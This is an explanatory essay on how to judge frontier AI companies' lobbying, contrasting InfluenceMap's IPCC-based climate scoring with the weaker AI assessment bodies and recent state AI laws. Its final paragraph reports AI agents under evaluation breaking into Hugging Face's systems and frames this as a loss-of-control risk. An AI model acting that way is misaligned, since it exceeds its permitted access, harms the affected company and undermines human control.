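# Judging AI companies' lobbying without an agreed policy benchmark

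## What does it take to judge a company's lobbying?

AI companies spend money and staff time trying to shape the laws that will govern them, and researchers, journalists and campaigners try to judge whether they do so responsibly. Most of this scrutiny falls on frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Judging their lobbying requires a benchmark, a standard for deciding whether a policy position is good, bad or mixed. Groups that score corporate climate lobbying base their benchmarks on the science assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. AI has no benchmark that is as widely accepted, and experts disagree about how large the danger is and which rules would reduce it.

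The fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024 is a typical case. The bill, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the means to fully shut down a covered model before training it. Google opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Yet Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

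Those two facts look like hypocrisy to a critic, and the complaint has continued since the debate over the bill ended. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) advises Google DeepMind to align its public-policy positions with its leadership's stated safety commitments.

Opponents of SB 1047 answered that it was a bad bill. One of their objections concerned the threshold that determined which models it covered. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they argued that lawmakers could not update the threshold with other metrics as the technology developed, so the law might cover routine development and miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating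 Frontier AI* (2025) reports that he thought it too broadly written and not properly based on risk, but CCIA is a trade association whose members include Google, so it is hardly a neutral source.

The two sides could agree on every fact in this story and still reach opposite verdicts, because they differ over whether a person who takes catastrophic risk seriously should have wanted SB 1047. Catastrophic risk here means the possibility that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage, through misuse or through loss of human control. Google's opposition needs explaining only if such a person should have wanted the bill.

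### What counts as lobbying

Policy engagement covers everything a company does to influence government policy, from meetings and consultation replies to advertising, political donations and trade association membership. Lobbying is the part that tries to persuade policymakers, and it is direct when the company does it in its own name. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) uses US federal disclosures to describe direct lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million, and its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the same quarter and Meta spent $5.99 million.

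These figures measure how much effort companies put into lobbying but reveal little about what they wanted. Anthropic's disclosed topics included AI safety standards, on which a company can press for stricter or weaker rules. Meta's total also includes spending on child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure. To find out what a company asked for, a reader has to check its letters, testimony and proposed amendments, if these are public.

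Indirect lobbying is lobbying by trade associations, political committees or other third parties on a company's behalf. CCIA's commentary on the California and New York bills is a mild example. An association's statements are hard to attribute to any one company, because it speaks for many members and each can disown a particular sentence. But ignoring indirect lobbying would let a company appear friendly to regulation in public while leaving the opposition to its associations.

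### Three standards

An **outside benchmark** is a standard from a source other than the company, such as a treaty, a law or a scientific body. A judge who uses one checks whether the company's position matches that standard. Climate scoring works this way.

A **consistency standard** compares the company's lobbying with its own statements and commitments. It is attractive in a field where people disagree about which policies are good, because it doesn't require a view on that.

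A **conduct standard** applies to how a company lobbies, regardless of which policy it favours. The criteria are whether the company lobbies openly and truthfully, and whether it tells legislators the same thing it tells the public.

Suppose a developer warns that its next model could help amateurs build a biological weapon and promises yearly outside audits. A bill would make such audits compulsory. Through a trade association, the developer asks the governor to veto the bill, citing a cost estimate that its staff know is inflated. Under the conduct standard, the inflated estimate is a fault, whatever the merits of audits. Under the consistency standard, the relevant fact is the developer's promise, though a company can promise audits without wanting the state to require them. Under an outside benchmark, the judgment depends on whether a credible authority has said that developers need compulsory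 audits.

The verdicts can easily differ. A company that thinks catastrophic risk is a fantasy, says so to everyone and openly fights every safety bill is consistent and well behaved. The Future of Life Institute complains that the leadership of Mistral, a French developer, "consistently downplays" frontier risk. Whatever such a company lobbies for, a critic will find little in its own statements to use against it, and only an outside benchmark could show that its position is bad.

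Parts of the second and third standards are already law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in 2026 as SB 315, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable. The clause does not specify an audience, so as written, it could cover a letter to a legislator, though no court has ruled on this yet. It would not cover the claim that a bill is unwise. The Act also allows fines for large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. This rule requires consistency in how a company builds and releases models, but the company can still lobby against the practices its framework describes.

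### The say-do accusation as an argument

A say-do accusation is the charge that a company's lobbying contradicts what it says about risk or regulation. Written out, it usually has this form:

1. The company believes R, for instance that its models could cause a catastrophe.
2. R calls for policy P.
3. The company opposed P.

Therefore the company's lobbying contradicts its beliefs about risk.

Premise 1 rests on speeches, essays and published safety documents. Nobody can inspect a company's beliefs, and its chief executive and its lobbyists may hold different ones, so a careful critic will claim only that the company has *said* R. The content of R also matters, because an executive who has said that AI "carries risks" has not said that it poses a catastrophic risk in the Illinois Act's sense. The Act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to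 the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Premise 3 rests on the record, which is often less clear than it seems because bills change. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she wrote that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes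 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A company that fought the first version and accepted the final one did oppose "the RAISE Act" at one point, but Hochul also objected to the first version.

Better evidence would reduce these difficulties. **Premise 2 is the one that needs a benchmark.** It is a claim about what ought to be done, and a company can fully accept the risk and still reject that claim. The company might say that P would not reduce R, as opponents of SB 1047 said of its threshold. It might say that P is too vague or too costly for the safety it provides, which was roughly Hochul's worry. Or it might say that the wrong government is acting. The White House made this last argument in March 2026, when it asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) quotes White House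 AI adviser David Sacks on a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes".

Each of these replies may be sincere, but a company that cared only about its costs would say the same thing, so studying the company's motives does not settle premise 2. Showing that R calls for *some* regulation does not help either, because many of these companies would agree and the accusation concerns a particular bill. If the critic cannot support premise 2, the critic is left with a disagreement about policy rather than a charge of hypocrisy.

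One shortcut is to take premise 2 from the company itself. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, did this when he called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, as ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports. The consistency standard is most persuasive in this form. But AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the bill also provided for annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board. The Carnegie Endowment notes that later state bills put less weight on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. A company could be sincere about a voluntary pledge and still object to how a bill would enforce it.

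### The laws and bills in dispute

Most of these accusations concern a handful of measures. The veto of California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*) pushed American state legislators towards disclosure. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law exactly a year later (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). It adopted key elements of a report by a state expert group (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025) and strengthens protection for employees who report safety violations (California Legislature, bill analysis).

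New York and Illinois followed, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions in all three laws nearly identical. The Illinois text and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) show that both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The duties differ. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot tie the auditor's fee to the result.

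The Illinois Act lets large developers choose the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which matters more for the question of benchmarks than the Act's audits do. A developer must publish how it defines these thresholds, but the Act doesn't set a level of risk above which developing or releasing a system is unacceptable. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and its own framework.

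The European Union's AI Act is mostly a product-safety law. It treats general-purpose models separately, in what the GW Regulatory Studies Center calls a "special carve-out". Developers of these models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

Federal preemption means a US federal law or policy that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The Senate rejected a broad version by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The Trump administration then tried other measures, none of them a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them: an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the White House framework of March 2026, and a draft policy statement on which the Federal Trade Commission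 sought comment in July.

| Measure | What it requires or would do | Status at the start of December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Shutdown capability and safety protocol before training; annual audits; incident reports within 72 hours; a regulatory board | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | AGORA; BillSponsor |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | In force since 1 January 2026 | Davis Wright Tremaine; The Paypers |
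| New York RAISE Act | Published framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; registration with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration portal already open | National Law Review |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement; published framework and yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Latham & Watkins |
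| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for models with systemic risk, also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Duties began in August 2025; the Act set August 2026 for the start of the Commission's enforcement powers | Text of the Act |
| Federal preemption proposals | Would override some or all state AI laws, with or without federal duties in their place | No statute; leading House bill under revision | Broadband Breakfast |

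The last row is the least settled. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the leading names on the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that increase with the developer's size. In exchange, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office said in September that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

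Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version has floor preemption, meaning that federal law would displace weaker state rules and leave stricter ones standing. Under ceiling preemption, states could not demand more than the federal rule does. A company that says it "supports a national standard" might mean either, and its support for H.R. 9925 in August would not show what it thinks of the December text.

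A federal floor also brings the benchmark problem into the statute, because someone would have to decide whether a given state law is "more protective" than the federal one. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed who would decide this as an open question.

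## How do the IPCC and the Paris Agreement make climate lobbying measurable?

A critic who accuses an oil company of hypocrisy over a climate bill must assume that the risk calls for that particular policy, the same premise that caused trouble over SB 1047. Climate critics can take this premise from outside bodies. Governments agreed to a limit on global warming in the Paris Agreement, the IPCC has assessed what would keep the world within it, and many governments have proposed laws to meet it. InfluenceMap, a nonprofit think tank, combines these into the benchmark for LobbyMap, its platform for scoring how companies and industry associations try to influence climate policy. In September 2024, LobbyMap covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations.

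### From the treaty to the score

States negotiated the Paris Agreement under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016) contains the Agreement's text. Article 2 sets two temperature aims, both relative to pre-industrial levels: "holding the increase in the global average temperature to well below 2 °C" and "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5 °C". Because these aims are global, on their own they give a government little guidance on what to do, and a company even less.

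The IPCC supplies some of the missing detail. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and its members are governments. It reviews published studies rather than doing its own research. These studies include large sets of emission pathways, which model how greenhouse gas emissions could change over the coming decades. According to InfluenceMap, the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C covered 90 pathways consistent with 1.5°C of warming and 132 consistent with 2°C, and its 2022 report on cutting emissions analysed more than 1,500 scenarios. The IPCC's authors look for what the pathways that meet the temperature limits have in common and state how confident they are in each finding. Governments comment on the drafts and approve the final text in plenary sessions, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later.

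National governments then decide what to do at home. Under Article 4, each party must prepare a "nationally determined contribution", a plan for cutting its emissions, and submit a new one every five years that should go further than the last. To carry out these plans, governments propose measures such as carbon taxes, vehicle standards and renewable energy targets. The plans may still fall short of the goal. When states adopted the Agreement, they noted that the plans submitted by then would lead to emissions of 55 gigatonnes in 2030, compared with the 40 gigatonnes they associated with staying below 2°C.

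InfluenceMap's analysts collect public evidence of what a company wants from governments, such as consultation replies, web pages, executives' speeches and calls with investors, and compare each item with a benchmark. InfluenceMap has automated parts of this work but still does much of it by hand, according to *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025).

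### Two kinds of benchmark

A science-based policy benchmark turns the IPCC's findings on one technology or sector into scoring criteria. InfluenceMap uses these benchmarks for broad positions, such as how long fossil gas should remain in the energy mix, and for policies that a government has not yet proposed. A government policy benchmark is a specific proposal from a public body responsible for carrying out the Paris Agreement. If the European Commission proposes a vehicle emissions standard, InfluenceMap can score carmakers by whether they support it.

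InfluenceMap calls its approach to government proposals "policy neutrality". It does not ask whether a carbon tax is well designed or whether a subsidy would be cheaper. It assumes that the responsible government's proposal is the best available standard, provided that the proposal meets these conditions:

- The proposal is specific, and the government has communicated it clearly.
- It is close to the government's original intent, before companies had much influence on it.
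- The government is still a party to the Paris Agreement.
- The proposal does not clearly conflict with IPCC guidance.

When a proposal fails the test on Paris membership or IPCC guidance, InfluenceMap scores companies against its science-based benchmarks instead.

Without the condition about original intent, a company could persuade a government to weaken a bill, endorse the weak version and earn a good score. In its methodology for the investor group Climate Action 100+, InfluenceMap (2024) therefore measures companies against the original ambition of a policy "as proposed". A similar rule for AI laws would probably make the first draft of New York's RAISE Act the benchmark, although the governor objected to that draft. The rule works if first drafts are usually sound and later changes usually come from self-interested companies. These assumptions are more plausible where the government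 has already committed to a goal and people can use the IPCC's findings to identify a draft that clearly conflicts with it.

InfluenceMap's *Methodology for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, from about 2020, treated government policy as the main standard and described scoring against IPCC findings as new and evolving. Since then the IPCC has published more detail on policies and technologies, and InfluenceMap now scores most of its evidence against science-based benchmarks, though a specific government proposal that meets the conditions still takes precedence.

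### Scoring a statement

With either benchmark, the analyst gives each piece of evidence a score on a five-point scale.

| Score | Compared with IPCC findings | Compared with a government proposal |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Detailed position in line with the findings | Strong support, or a push to make the policy stronger |
| +1 | Broadly in line | General support |
| 0 | Unclear whether it is in line | Unclear whether it is supportive |
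| -1 | Appears out of line | Unsupportive, or supportive with conditions that would weaken the policy |
| -2 | Contradicts the findings | Opposition |

InfluenceMap illustrates its benchmark for fossil gas with real statements. An Indian steelmaker got +1 for acknowledging that gas, though less polluting than coal, would still add significantly to its emissions. The chief executive of the Energy Users Association of Australia got 0 for calling for policy that holds down prices and decarbonises the energy system, because it was unclear whether his position fitted a 1.5°C pathway. A company got -1 for crediting natural gas on its web page with lowering carbon emissions, without setting clear conditions on capturing carbon or limiting methane leaks. Mike Sommers, who runs the American Petroleum Institute, got -2 for a post urging American leaders to encourage oil and gas development.

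Suppose that one company had made all four statements. In a simplified calculation, its average would be:

(1 + 0 - 1 - 2) / 4 = -0.5

LobbyMap reports scores from 0, for full opposition, to 100, for full support. To convert the average, add 2 so that the scale starts at zero, then divide by the scale's length of 4:

(-0.5 + 2) / 4 = 0.375, or 37.5 out of 100

According to InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions*, a score above 75 indicates broad support for policy in line with the Paris goal, and a score between 50 and 75 indicates mixed engagement. A score below 50 indicates that a company is increasingly out of line with that goal. The imaginary company's score would be well below 50.

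InfluenceMap weights the evidence in its real scores. Consultation replies and statements by senior managers count for more than other sources, and positions on specific policies count for more than general remarks about climate change. Recent evidence counts for more than older evidence, and InfluenceMap drops anything older than five years. The weights also vary by sector, so vehicle emissions rules matter more in a carmaker's score.

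These choices can change the result considerably. If the -2 statement in the example counted three times as much as each of the others, the average would fall to -1 and the score to 25. If the +1 statement counted three times as much instead, the score would be 50, on the border of mixed engagement. Even with a benchmark to determine whether each statement is good or bad, someone has to decide how much each one counts.

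### Who chose the temperature?

InfluenceMap describes positions that fit its benchmarks as "science-aligned". The term fairly describes how it compares policies with the temperature goal, but the goal itself is a political choice. Scientists can estimate how much more damage 2°C of warming would do than 1.5°C, but they cannot establish by research alone how much damage is acceptable or how much the world should pay to avoid it.

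The Open Knowledge Foundation's comparison of drafts shows that on 9 December 2015, days before the Paris conference ended, negotiators were still considering several options for the temperature goal. One was "below 2 °C", while another combined "well below 2°C" with efforts towards 1.5°C. States adopted the 1.5°C aim before they knew what emissions level it would require. In the decision that adopted the Agreement, they invited the IPCC to produce a report on 1.5°C by 2018 and left the level to be identified in that report.

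The Paris goal is political, but it can still serve as a benchmark because nearly every government accepted it, and a company that wants a weaker goal can be expected to say so. A company that understands the science can still score badly if it thinks limiting warming to 1.5°C is too expensive or no longer achievable. Future 500's *Demystifying InfluenceMap* notes that companies may diverge from the IPCC's policy conclusions for various reasons. A low score shows that a company opposes policies that fit the Paris goal. To show that the company also contradicts its own beliefs, a critic needs evidence that it endorsed the goal.

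A limit of 2°C allows more emissions than a limit of 1.5°C, so it leaves more time to retire gas plants and more room for industries that are difficult to clean up. A company that supports a slower transition might reasonably claim to respect the "well below 2 °C" part of Article 2. InfluenceMap takes the stricter reading and prefers findings from pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, meaning that warming does not go far above the limit before coming back down. It gives second preference to findings from less ambitious pathways that still meet the Paris limits.

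There is a good case for the stricter reading, since parties promised to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C and opposing those efforts hardly fits the promise. The Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, an investor-led framework, also uses 1.5°C. But Article 2 uses firmer language for 2°C, and summaries often omit this difference. Kolli and colleagues, for instance, describe the Agreement's goal simply as limiting warming to 1.5°C.

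Article 2 also requires parties to take account of equity and of countries' different responsibilities and capabilities. InfluenceMap's *Science-Based Benchmark Database* therefore adapts some benchmarks for policy engagement in countries outside the top 100 by GDP per person. InfluenceMap chose this cut-off, which is not in the treaty. Because of it, the same statement about gas could score differently in the countries ranked 100th and 101st.

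### From pathways to policies

The IPCC describes its reports as "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive". *What IPCC energy pathways tell us about Paris-aligned policies and investments*, from the think tank International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), likewise says that the IPCC projects the results of different scenarios without directly telling policymakers which path to take. A finding that gas use falls in 1.5°C pathways is a claim about models, and it doesn't establish whether a company should support a particular law to reduce gas use.

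InfluenceMap replies that it does not prescribe policies either and only compares companies' positions with the IPCC's assessment of likely effects. This is true of the comparison, but investors use the result to judge companies. Climate Action 100+ uses LobbyMap to help assess whether companies meet, partially meet or do not meet investors' criteria. A direct lobbying score below 50 puts a company in the lowest grade.

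Judging lobbying on new oil and gas projects depends on how the IPCC's findings are interpreted. IISD's *Lighting the Path* concluded from the IPCC's pathways that limiting warming to 1.5°C rules out developing any new fields. Carbon Brief's *New fossil fuels 'incompatible’ with 1.5C goal, comprehensive analysis finds* observed that IISD's explicit conclusions about fossil fuel investment went beyond the IPCC's report. Yet InfluenceMap gives a score of -2 to statements that support new investment in gas.

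InfluenceMap has solid grounds for treating support for new fossil fuel infrastructure as misaligned. The IPCC found that keeping existing infrastructure running would already produce more emissions than a 1.5°C pathway allows, so some combination of early closures, lower use and cancelled projects would be necessary. It is reasonable to infer that adding more infrastructure makes the goal harder to reach. But that combination can vary, and the owner of a proposed pipeline could argue that closing coal plants early would make room for it. InfluenceMap's benchmark classes that argument as misaligned without a test of whether it is true for that pipeline.

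According to InfluenceMap's summary of the IPCC, the role of gas shrinks by 20 to 60 percent by 2050, depending on the pathway. At the lower end, most of today's gas use would continue, though the IPCC also finds that carbon capture will be key if gas is to keep a role in electricity. To score +2, a company has to support strong intervention to remove "unabated" gas, meaning gas burned without carbon capture. It can score -1 for emphasising how costly or technically difficult the transition would be. These difficulties may be real, and the IPCC assesses how feasible different options are. The benchmark is therefore firmer on the direction of the transition than on its speed or cost.

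InfluenceMap's scoring of nuclear power shows how a benchmark can cope with disagreement between pathways. *Nuclear Power in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Hausker, 2023) reports that nuclear energy grows by 90 percent by 2050 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with immediate action, but with a large spread between scenarios. InfluenceMap doesn't reward support for nuclear power as such. EDF, the French energy company, got +2 for supporting it alongside rapid growth of renewables and an end to coal. The president of the Consumer Energy Alliance got -2 for defending it together with fossil fuels while attacking policies to reduce emissions. An Australian statement that called nuclear power "uneconomic" and a poor fit for the country got +2 on the gas benchmark because it supported replacing fossil fuels with renewables and storage.

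So two companies can hold opposite views on nuclear power and both score well. The benchmark scores companies on whether they want to replace fossil fuels, and not on questions the pathways leave open, which is a sensible way to use uncertain evidence.

Carbon capture and storage traps carbon dioxide from a factory or power plant and stores it underground. Lobbying on it is harder to judge, because a company can use accurate statements about the technology to support a misleading conclusion. Gabbatiss (2026) notes in *Does the world need ‘carbon capture and storage’ to reach net-zero?* that the IPCC calls it "critical" for cutting emissions from key sectors. But IISD points out that the IPCC also treats heavy reliance on such technologies, which are unproven at scale, as one of the greatest risks to the 1.5°C limit. Hausker adds that the amount of carbon capture in electricity generation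 varies widely between scenarios.

InfluenceMap's *Corporate Advocacy on Carbon Capture and Storage (CCS)* (2023) judged over 80 percent of the evidence of corporate engagement on carbon capture from 2021 to 2023 to be out of line with IPCC guidance. Some companies used carbon capture to argue against moving away from fossil fuels. Others promoted it without explaining where it should be used. This second kind of misalignment is more debatable, because a company that asks for a tax credit without giving details may be hiding a plan to prolong oil production or may just be keeping its letter short. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Capture and Storage Association (CCSA)* gives the technology's British trade body 52 out of 100, just above the range that indicates growing misalignment.

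### When governments and the IPCC disagree

The same study of carbon capture compared the positions of 21 national governments with those of the oil and gas sector and found that 17 reflected the industry's position on carbon capture and the future of fossil fuels. This is awkward for a method that relies on governments as an authority. If most governments agree with the companies, simply deferring to governments would give those companies good marks.

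InfluenceMap puts IPCC guidance above government policy when the two conflict, but its analysts then have to decide when a conflict is clear enough. In May 2024, Australia published a Future Gas Strategy, which set out how gas would support the move to net zero emissions. InfluenceMap argued in *Australia’s “Future Gas Strategy” Is the Latest Climate Policy to Be Captured* (2024) that the strategy repeated misleading industry claims and contradicted IPCC guidance by giving gas a prolonged role to 2050 and beyond. On that reading, a company gets no credit for supporting the strategy, even though Australia is a party to the Paris Agreement.

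InfluenceMap may well be right about Australia, but policy neutrality is narrower than the name suggests. It applies only after InfluenceMap has judged that a proposal is compatible with the IPCC and that companies have not already shaped it. Those judgments are easy when a government proposes to abolish its climate targets, but much more open to dispute when it proposes a slow transition that relies heavily on carbon capture, because pathways differ on how fast to move and how much carbon capture to use.

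### The American withdrawals

By leaving the Paris Agreement, the United States has tested the benchmark more severely than Australia has. President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* reports that a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 stated an intention to leave the UNFCCC and the IPCC as well. Withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect one year after written notice. The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so a government leaves by no longer taking part. The US had already missed an IPCC plenary in March 2025, its first absence since the panel was founded, and another that October.

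The withdrawal removes US federal policy from the government benchmarks, because only proposals from parties to the Agreement count. Under a rule that dates from Trump's first term, InfluenceMap uses IPCC findings to score engagement with the policies of government bodies that have rejected the Agreement. Its methodology gives the US Environmental Protection Agency "as of November 2019" as an example. The first Trump administration filed notice to leave that month, and the exit took effect a year later.

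Suppose the agency proposes to repeal a limit on power plant emissions, and a utility backs the repeal. If every government proposal counted as a benchmark, the utility would get a positive score. Under InfluenceMap's rule, the analyst judges the repeal against 1.5°C pathways, so the utility will probably get a negative score. This standard stays the same when the administration changes.

IPCC findings are less detailed than federal rules and often consist of ranges across many scenarios. A federal rule contains dates, limits and exemptions, so an analyst can see whether a company's proposed amendment would weaken it. Under President Joe Biden, the US had also pledged to cut emissions by 50 to 52 percent from 2005 levels by 2030, but its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement removes that pledge as a national benchmark. Analysts therefore have to rely more on their own interpretation.

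InfluenceMap normally accepts state governments' proposals as benchmarks if they help to deliver the country's contribution under the Paris Agreement. A country outside the Agreement has no such contribution, and InfluenceMap's published conditions do not settle whether a Californian climate bill still counts as a government benchmark. Its analysts could score companies' positions on the bill against IPCC findings, but they would then have to judge the bill's merits more directly than policy neutrality normally requires.

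The existing IPCC reports are still usable, and the US took part in the plenary sessions of the cycle that produced them. Carbon Brief counts 55 authors from US institutions working on the next set, but as things stand the US government will have no say over the wording. The IPCC has also lost its largest funder, the US, which has provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history.

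This doesn't make the science less accurate, and Argus Media still counts 194 signatories to the Paris Agreement without the US. But an American company will be able to say that its own government does not accept the Paris goal and did not approve the IPCC's latest findings. InfluenceMap can score that company as precisely as the IPCC's findings allow, but the company's defenders in Washington will be harder to persuade that the score is based on a standard they share.

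## Does AI safety have a scientific authority like the IPCC?

InfluenceMap can score a gas company's lobbying because the IPCC has assessed which emission pathways stay within a temperature limit, and because governments approved the findings. Two bodies now assess AI for governments in a broadly similar way. But governments do not approve the text of their reports, and neither body works out which policies would keep AI's risks within a limit.

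### The International AI Safety Report

The older body dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the body. The first edition came out in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues published *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February 2026.

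A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback on drafts. The nominating countries named in the report include China, India and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. The writers have full discretion over the content, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

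Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed drafts. This makes it harder for them to call the report uninformed, but it also means they have commented on evidence that critics might use to judge their lobbying.

Unlike the IPCC's member governments, the governments behind Bengio's report do not approve its text, so they can disown its findings more easily. Skipping this approval also lets his team work quickly. The team issued two shorter updates between the first and second editions because a yearly report could not keep up with the field, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

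The 2026 edition describes four scenarios for 2030, which its writers developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

- **Progress stalls.** AI systems quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need detailed human supervision.
- **Progress slows.** Systems become useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own errors.
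- **Progress continues.** Systems complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month, with people giving high-level direction.
- **Progress accelerates.** Systems match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own.

Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible. They also report a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimates were 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction.

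The OECD scenarios vary widely, but so do IPCC pathways, so uncertainty alone would not stop the scenarios from serving as a benchmark. The larger difference is that a pathway that meets the Paris goal shows how emissions would have to change to respect a temperature limit. The OECD scenarios describe what AI might be able to do, without starting from a level of risk that governments want to stay below. A legislator weighing compulsory audits could reasonably think the audits would be a waste of money if progress stalls and far too weak if it accelerates.

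Like the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. The IPCC, however, can draw on decades of research comparing how different policies affect emissions. The AI report describes practices such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, reporting incidents and layering safeguards, but has much less evidence of how well they work. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but it remained uncertain how effective those frameworks were in practice.

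### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed 40 members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations to three-year terms, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it.

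Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", the same wording the IPCC uses. Its members serve in a personal capacity and control the text. They affirm "broad" agreement with the findings, and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

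At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). His appeal was political, and the panel's report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations, so neither is the UN's scientific position on AI regulation.

The panel's first thematic brief followed in September and covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel warned in its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control.

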